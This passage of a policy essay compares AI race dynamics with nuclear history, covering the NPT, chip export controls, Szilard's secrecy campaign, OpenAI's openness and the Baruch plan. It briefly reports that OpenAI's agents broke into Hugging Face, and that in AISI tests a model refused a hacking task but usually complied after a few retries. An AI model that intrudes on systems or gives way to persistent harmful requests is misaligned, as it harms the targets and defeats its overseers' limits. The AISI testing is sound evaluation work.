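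Accounts differ on why the 11th NPT Review Conference ended without a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash Over Nuclear* reports that the United States accused Iran of keeping inspectors out of nuclear sites bombed in 2025, and that Iran accused the United States of obstructing the talks. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) instead attributes the failure to differing views on disarmament. The two explanations are compatible, since a final document needs everyone's approval and one serious dispute can block it.

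Some members also complain about the technology they were promised. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) objected in July that the IAEA spends most of its regular budget on inspections, leaving technical cooperation dependent on voluntary contributions. Iran has an obvious interest in criticising inspections, but its complaint concerns a real weakness of Article IV, which promises an exchange of technology without specifying who will pay for it. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), writing for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that members remained divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

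The treaty remains in force, and these failures have not led to a wave of withdrawals. In the model, a laggard that feels cheated goes back to racing. For most non-nuclear states, racing would be expensive and might make them less safe, so they stay in a bargain they consider unfair. This helps limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also means the nuclear states have had little to fear from neglecting their side.

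The treaty also did little about the race between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first draft together, largely to keep other countries out of a competition that the two of them continued. Neither offered the other reactors in return for fewer missiles. A bargain between the United States and China over AI would therefore be different and harder, because it would require one of the two main competitors to accept second place.

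Trager recognises this difficulty in his proposal for autonomous weapons. He would authorise a few countries to develop them and offer security guarantees to countries that do not, because "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". If he is right, a bargain modelled on the NPT could limit the number of countries in an AI race, but the leading ones would keep racing.

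### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, *Chips for Peace*, adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that joined them, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues at GovAI described several ways to share the benefits of AI. A country could provide resources such as computing power, give others access to finished AI systems, or share some of the money AI earns. They also point out that people support sharing for different reasons, including economic growth and greater independence for poorer countries. A programme designed to help poor countries might not reach the countries most able to compete in an AI arms race.

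Stafford and Trager's model suggests that some of these options are more useful than others for securing restraint. Passing on money has all the problems of cash payments described above. Access to a finished system over the internet has similar problems, because the recipient can use the system without learning how to build it. If the leader keeps improving the system, the recipient falls further behind as a developer, and the leader can eventually cut off access without starting a race. Knowledge and computing power would preserve the recipient's ability to compete. That ability would make the leader's promise more believable, but it also worries the leader's own security officials.

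Most countries have no realistic chance of building a frontier model, so a leading country would be offering them technology in exchange for giving up something they were not going to do. There may be good reasons to help them anyway, such as fairness or support for common rules. But for slowing a race, the important recipients are the few countries close enough to compete, above all China. O'Keefe's proposal instead starts with American allies.

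### American chip controls

So far, the United States has mostly withheld technology from China and has not offered it in exchange for restraint.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to less capable chips, more equipment and more countries |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule requires licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for some allies, and also covers the parameters of advanced models |
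| November 2026 | Covers chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule |

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the first two measures as an attempt to slow China's military modernisation. The 2023 rules were also meant to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through other countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule included some sharing. According to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would protect the most advanced technology while the United States continued to "broadly share the benefits with partner countries". Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, replied that the rule would waste America's advantage by keeping its products from the rest of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would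 not enforce the rule. Even if enforced, the rule would have given countries better access mainly for their close ties to the United States, without requiring them to limit their own AI development.

The latest rule came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) explains that the rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than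 developers use to train a frontier model.

The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts using them to serve a restricted company above the limit, that use requires permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

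Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the US government dropped its controls on exporting model parameters when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. US export controls now apply mainly to chips.

These controls could still be useful in a bargain. Stafford and Trager suggest that limiting the spread of a technology preserves its value as a reward. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the government will decide applications for data-centre licences case by case, so it could, in principle, grant them in return for Chinese commitments on AI. But the rule does not provide for such an exchange. A Chinese company faces the limit because of where it has its headquarters, and cannot escape it by promising to avoid dangerous research.

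Withholding chips also changes the gap between the two countries, which affects whether they would make a deal. If the controls work, China falls further behind and has more reason to accept a deal, but the United States has less reason to offer one. If China responds by making enough good chips of its own, the United States can no longer bargain with American chips. A deal would be easiest while China still needs the chips and the United States still fears losing. President Trump's confidence in the American lead suggests that he does not have that fear.

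### Whether AI has a harmless part to trade

The nuclear bargain depends on telling a power programme from a weapons programme. The same knowledge contributes to both, as India's test showed, but a country needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium to make a weapon. A country can therefore have a power station while inspectors look for the material and plants that would turn a civil programme into a military one.

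Stafford and Trager draw a similar line between basic and transformative AI, but in their model the two are stages of the same research, and nobody knows in advance which discovery will be the last step. They suggest that a real agreement could let the laggard work in related areas as long as it did not get too close to the forbidden technology. Someone would have to decide what counts as too close. Companies also build general-purpose models that write software, help with scientific research and find weaknesses in computer systems, so a government that shared such a model for its civilian benefits would share the dangerous abilities too.

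The benefits of narrow systems are easier to separate from progress toward superintelligence. A model that forecasts the weather or reads medical scans can be valuable without bringing its owner much closer to superintelligence. A country with few AI researchers might promise to give up frontier AI in exchange for help with such systems. China can build them itself, so offering them would not persuade it to make the same promise.

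Chips are valuable enough to trade for restraint, but the same chips that run a hospital's software today could help train a frontier model next year. The leader could limit the number of chips it shares or keep them in data centres it can monitor. However, a laggard that depends on a data centre its rival can switch off loses much of its power to threaten to resume the race, and that threat is its reason to expect the leader to keep sharing.

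The leader could also hand over older models, which is closest to the deal Stafford and Trager describe. The laggard would get something useful that the leader had already tested, and the leader would keep its newest work. But the offer is worth little if companies have already published models that are just as good.

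## Publishing the technology openly

In 1939, nuclear physicists had to decide whether to publish work that a rival could use, as AI companies do now. War in Europe was close, and governments had taken little interest in the physicists' research.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 he also suggested a wider agreement, under which physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would show each other dangerous results but not publish them. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the version he had in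 mind at the time.

The discovery of fission made the idea realistic. A chain reaction is possible if each splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split at least one more. In February 1939, Szilard warned the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie that this could lead to extremely dangerous bombs. According to their correspondence, Szilard promised to send a cable if American physicists decided to stop publishing. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

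Szilard was meanwhile trying to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, whose first response was "Nuts!" Fermi eventually agreed to delay the Columbia group's papers because Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

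Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr also went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Joliot-Curie refused. Weart gives several reasons:

- He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away.
- His team doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from only two refugees.
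- If someone else published first, the team might lose funding for its work on nuclear power.
- Copies of the private manuscripts would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

The team also wrongly believed that an American news service had already reported the same discovery. Later in April, Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question.

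That condition suggests a stag hunt. A laboratory that withheld its results while others published would give up credit and money without keeping anything secret. Szilard had only a few weeks to convince each group that the others would withhold theirs too.

On 22 April, the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. The paper may also have encouraged the first Soviet work.

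### What the secrecy achieved

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. At Szilard's urging, Columbia asked Fermi not to publish the result. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

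Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper on how a reactor could produce the element later called plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process without realising its importance. Other scientists protested, and a committee under Gregory Breit soon began to review American papers on fission before publication. The physicists set up this system without the government.

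Katja Grace investigated the campaign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In her summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI notes that nobody had independently checked these conclusions. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the campaign had "a modest amount of success". He thinks its main legacy was the review of papers for security, which later became part of the secrecy around the American bomb project.

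Secrecy meant to keep results from an enemy can also keep them from allies. British scientists, like the Germans, went on treating carbon as an unlikely choice for a reactor.

When an open field suddenly becomes secretive, rivals can infer which results matter. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed from foreign journals that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the previous autumn, so Flerov's letter probably added to existing suspicions.

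### How the bomb's secrets spread

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Others at the laboratory, including the physicist Theodore Hall, also passed on secrets. The Soviet bomb of 1949 was largely a copy of the American design.

The United States published some of the information itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth. He argued that citizens could make wise decisions about nuclear policy only if they understood it. The report left out the bomb's design but described the main ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Soviet scientists could therefore see which methods had worked, and a Russian translation soon followed.

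In 1951, a committee of the US Congress concluded that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months in building an atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway later estimated one to two years. Both estimates are hard to check because they depend on what would have happened without the spying. But the Soviet Union already had capable physicists, and stolen documents could not replace the work of finding uranium and building reactors. Better security might have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six, but it would not have prevented the race.

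Vannevar Bush made a similar point to President Truman in September 1945, in a memorandum that Wellerstein quotes. He expected the Soviet Union to learn much of American science through spying, while the United States would learn little of Soviet science. Secrecy would also keep the science from most American researchers. Bush thought the real secrets were in the details of building the bomb and manufacturing its materials, so sharing the science would give away very little.

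An open-weight AI model doesn't fit his distinction between science and manufacturing, because the finished product is as easy to copy as a scientific paper.

### OpenAI's promise to share its work

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its founders said they wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly as possible. They planned to encourage researchers to publish their work and to share any patents with the world. Musk argued at the time that if everyone had powerful AI, no individual or small group could use it to dominate the rest.

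The announcement started a debate about whether AI research should be open. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people concerned about AI safety disagreed with each other, and that many feared concentrating the power to build general AI in a few hands.

OpenAI's leaders had doubts within weeks. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, emailed Musk about an essay that criticised openness on the grounds that, if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough computers build the unsafe kind first. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, which did not require sharing the science, though he thought sharing was useful for now to recruit researchers. Musk agreed. OpenAI released the exchange in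 2024, after Musk sued the company.

OpenAI then became more closed in stages. In 2019, it delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because of possible misuse. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 only as an online service. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

In August 2025, OpenAI published a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before it launched GPT-5. On the capability index compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation, the open model scores about 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI was again publishing useful technology openly, but not its best model.

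The case that OpenAI widened access to AI is fairly strong. Its early papers and models helped researchers everywhere, and ChatGPT gave hundreds of millions of people access to advanced AI. But most of that access came from selling a service, which a company can change or withdraw at any time.

OpenAI also added a competitor. Altman had written to Musk in May 2015 that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. OpenAI was set up partly to stop one company from dominating AI, but it contributed to a race among at least four American companies. The Armstrong model suggests that additional teams near the front usually make a race more dangerous.

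We don't know what Google would have done with a longer lead. It might have taken more care, or it might have used its position in ways that OpenAI's founders feared. But the evidence suggests that OpenAI sped up the race rather than slowing it. Google hurried to launch its own chatbot within months of ChatGPT's release.

### Two opposite effects on a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom distinguishes between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good for present and future generations. He is less sure about source code and science, because sharing them could leave developers more closely matched just as advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win the race if it used any safety method that slowed it down.

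Openness can also reduce the advantage of being first. If the winner is going to publish its system, its rivals will soon have it too, so developers have less reason to take risks to win. Openness also makes it harder for one company to monopolise the technology.

These two effects work against each other in the Armstrong model. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Publication can shrink the lead, but it can also lower enmity by making a rival's victory less harmful. The numbers below are illustrative.

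| Situation | Leader's margin | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 0.4 | 1 | 60% |
| Publication halves the margin | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |
| It also halves enmity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| It cuts enmity to a quarter | 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% |

If publication halves the leader's margin, it has to more than halve enmity to make the race safer.

Publishing today's model can narrow the gap between developers right away. But the prize for winning shrinks only if rivals believe that the winner will also publish the final, most valuable system, which it will have the strongest reasons to keep secret. OpenAI's history makes such a promise hard to believe, because it published freely while its models were worth little and stopped as they became valuable. If developers share early and close up later, openness narrows the gap, which is its more dangerous effect, without shrinking the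 prize much.

### How far behind open models are

In 2026, the developers that publish their best models are mostly behind the leaders. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, while the American leaders keep their best models closed. Publishing a model brings every weaker developer up to roughly the publisher's level, but it does not directly bring the publisher closer to the leader, which can study the model too.

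Epoch AI measured how far the best available open model lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that open model. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the older closed model's. An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found an average lag of three months.

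*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the institute's own tests of hacking ability on 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had previously found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

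Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result from October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, earlier tests in 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
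| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The general lag grew slightly. The two organisations use different cyber tests, so the October figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again since July. AISI also warns that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

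The general figures probably understate the true gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones. It also cannot count models that leading companies have not released. The online analysis *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from running open models on outside services that reduce their quality.

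Chinese models trail American ones by a similar lag. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. China is therefore close behind, although a published model does not give it the computing power to train the next one.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can copy some of a closed model's ability without seeing its parameters by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This method is usually called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Google has a similar complaint that someone allegedly sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it works, according to Fast Company Middle East.

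DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. It compared their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. "Active parameters" are the ones a model uses at each step.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
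| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of the original's score on MATH but loses more than half of it on GPQA. A laggard that tests its copy only on easy or familiar problems could overestimate how much it has gained.

Distillation can also take little data. About 4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The Epoch AI author guesses that distillation could cut the computing power a lagging developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If distillation cut the requirement to a third, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink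 to about threefold.

Sometimes knowing that a technology works is enough for others to reproduce it. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with much less computing power. The bombing of Hiroshima likewise proved to the Soviet Union that an atomic bomb was possible.

Keeping parameters secret therefore slows the spread of AI but does not stop it. A company can make distillation harder by limiting access to its best models or not releasing them at all. But this would also make it harder for rivals and the public to know what those models can do.

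### A release that nobody can take back

When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. AISI points out that developers permanently give up these options when they release a model's weights openly. Anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to carry out a hacking task, but usually complied after only a few more attempts.

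The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. If a closed model finds a new way to attack computers, defenders have perhaps four to seven months before an open model can do the same. But they don't always use that time well, and attackers can be quick. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

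Defenders of open models say closed models are worse. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, argues in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that closed systems will soon control much of the information people see. He considers this a greater danger than any catastrophe from misuse of open models. An open model also lets hospitals or governments keep their data private, and its developer cannot suddenly change it or cut them off.

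Open parameters also let outside researchers look for flaws, and AISI uses them in some of its own safety work. The benefit is smaller than in ordinary open-source software, where users can install a correction once someone finds a flaw. If someone finds a dangerous ability in a published model, the people who want to misuse it can keep the old version.

Supporters also say that open models help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital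 can.

The risk of concentrated power is the best argument for openness. If one company had the only advanced AI, the rest of the world would depend on its good intentions. Open models reduce that danger for existing technology and put downward pressure on prices. However, they don't give everyone an equal chance to build the next frontier model, which still requires huge amounts of computing power. They are also months behind the best closed models, which would matter a great deal if a short lead could be decisive.

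These arguments support publishing models whose abilities are already widespread and well understood. They are weaker for a model with a new and dangerous ability, because a developer that waits can still publish later but cannot undo publication. Testing the model first and giving defenders early access would preserve many of the benefits, much as Breit's committee allowed harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a few scientists.

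Such a delay would still have to meet Joliot-Curie's condition. If American companies held back a dangerous model and a Chinese company published an equivalent one months later, their restraint would have delayed public access only by those months. The White House has a voluntary framework for checking some closed models for cyber risks, but The Next Web reports that the framework did not cover open models as of August 2026.

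## Putting decisions under one international authority

Joliot-Curie would have accepted secrecy only if every important laboratory had joined. In 1946 the United States proposed an extreme form of joint authority to end the competition: one international agency would run all dangerous nuclear work.

### Why inspection alone would not work

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three senior businessmen. Seven weeks later they finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

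In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the plan they had started from, a treaty in which countries promised not to build bombs and let inspectors check. A plant that makes fuel for a power station does much the same work as one that makes fuel for a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended.

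Inspectors would also need enormous access. A single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium might need 300 of them, and they would check the workers as well as the accounts and instruments. They would have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too.

The consultants doubted that talented people would want to work as inspectors. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and might not recognise a new kind of factory. Their constant questions would offend the country they were inspecting. Each country could also suspect that its rivals were cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

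### An agency that owned the uranium

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled it controlled the first step towards any bomb. Thorium could also help produce bomb material, but only for someone who already had uranium.

They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into bomb fuel, or making the weapon. Only the agency could do dangerous work.

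| Reserved for the agency | Open to countries and companies, under licence where necessary |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors |
| Making plutonium | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

Denatured fuel contains added material that makes it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as the technology changed.

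This arrangement would make cheating much easier to recognise. If a country opened its own uranium mine, other governments would not have to prove that it wanted a bomb, because the mine itself would be illegal. The consultants called this a "red light". A secret programme would have to hide every step from the mine to the weapon, and they thought this impossible for a programme large enough to be a threat.

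The agency's engineers would also do much of the inspecting. An engineer who advised on a licensed reactor would learn a great deal about it, and the agency's own research would keep its staff up to date. If the agency suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to grant access.

The plan combined distributed decisions with shared knowledge. Barnard and colleagues concluded, much as Bohr had, that international control could not last unless all countries had the same knowledge.

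### Plants in several countries

Because of the large American plants, other countries in 1946 had to choose between trusting the United States and starting secret programmes. The consultants wanted the agency to spread its plants and stockpiles over several countries to create what they called a strategic balance.

They did not expect the agency to defend these plants, because a small United Nations guard could not stop the host country's army from seizing one. But a seizure would give other countries a clear warning, and they could respond by taking over the similar plants on their own territory.

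Under the American plan, the world would have been more likely to notice a race but would have had less time to stop it, because the balance would have brought more countries close to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN, said that a country starting from nothing might need several years. Once the basic knowledge was public and the agency had built its plants, a country that seized one might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

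### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to negotiate for the United States. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, Baruch eventually accepted most of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan but made one major change, insisting on definite penalties. The plan's consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

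In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch listed offences ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the work of the proposed international agency. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in these cases, and *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, adds that he wanted a simple majority to decide.

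The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The Carnegie Endowment describes this as a promise to eliminate the whole American stockpile once the agency could ensure that no other country could build a bomb.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, then destroy all stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to prevent harmful uses of atomic energy. Gromyko wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

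In July the Soviet representative told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he wanted the Security Council to deal with violations. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so it could have blocked any punishment against itself.

### From the vote of 1946 to the Soviet test

The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables from Stalin's papers. In October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's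 system.

By 30 December, Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make ordinary decisions by majority vote, but he still refused to give up the veto over punishments. That day, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on Baruch's principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan.

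The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In March 1947 the Council asked the commission for a second report. The commission issued a third in May 1948, and the Council considered it the next month, as the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records. By then, the United States was proposing to suspend the commission's work.

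After the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up, and any agreement would have had to disarm two countries. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026).

### Who had to go first

Both plans were meant to leave no country with atomic bombs, but they put different countries at risk during the transition. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left most of the timetable to negotiators but required the agency to start with raw materials. The table below combines the report's stages with Baruch's condition that the bombs be given up last.

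| Stage | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up | What each gains | Who is exposed if the other side stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Some secret theoretical information | Nothing yet | The US gets a chance of agreement. The USSR gets information. | The US, because the information could cut up to a year from a five-year bomb programme |
| 2. Control of raw materials | Its uranium and more scientific knowledge | Its uranium and the secrecy of its deposits | Each can check the other's supply. | Mainly the USSR, because the US still has bombs and plants |
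| 3. Control of plants | Its production plants and technical know-how | The right to build plants of its own | The US gets a check on Soviet production. The USSR gets agency plants on its territory. | Both, because either could seize local plants, but the US also still has bombs |
| 4. Disposal of bombs | Its bombs and the knowledge of how to build them | Nothing further | The USSR escapes the American threat. The US gets little that it does not already have. | The US, if the USSR has kept a secret programme |

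The last stage is the weak point because the Soviet Union has by then given up its mines and its right to build plants, so the United States gains little by keeping its promise. Soviet leaders could foresee this and refuse to hand over their uranium. In Stafford and Trager's model, a promise of regular cash payments fails for a similar reason.

Spreading the plants around the world could have given the United States a reason to finish the plan. If it had kept its bombs after the third stage, the Soviet Union could have seized the agency's plants on Soviet territory and started making its own bombs.

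Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. It would still have had the plants and experts to build more, but it would have been vulnerable until it had done so.

Smaller steps can make this kind of risk easier to accept. Suppose a completed plan is worth 10 to the Soviet Union compared with no agreement, and giving up its uranium while the Americans keep their bombs costs it 5. If *p* is the probability that the United States finishes the plan, joining is worth

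10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5.

The Soviet Union should therefore join if *p* is above one-third. If smaller steps cut its possible loss to 2, it should join if *p* is above one-sixth. But if Stalin preferred having his own bomb to a completed plan, a negative value would replace the 10, and no timetable could have persuaded him to join.

### Why the plan failed

Soviet evidence suggests that Stalin badly wanted his own bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Holloway warns that Stalin's close attention to the negotiations does not mean he wanted them to succeed. Stalin also had a reason to offer a sensible-looking alternative, because it would make it harder for the United States to gain politically from its monopoly.

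Gromyko was speaking long after the events, and he had defended the Soviet position himself. He also said that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin's determination depended partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

The American terms gave good reason for suspicion. Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly called the Baruch Plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, also conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position throughout the transition, which would have worried Soviet readers.

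Baruch's demand to remove the veto probably made less difference than the argument over it suggests. The report the commission adopted said a grave violation might give countries a right to defend themselves under the UN Charter. They would not need the Security Council's permission for that, so removing the veto would have added little to their power to respond. Yet the demand allowed Gromyko to present his refusal as a defence of the Charter.

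Dropping the demand might not have saved the plan, though. In November 1948, a draft directive for the Soviet delegation still rejected quotas on atomic production unless countries banned the weapons. The order of the steps remained a problem even when punishment wasn't at issue.

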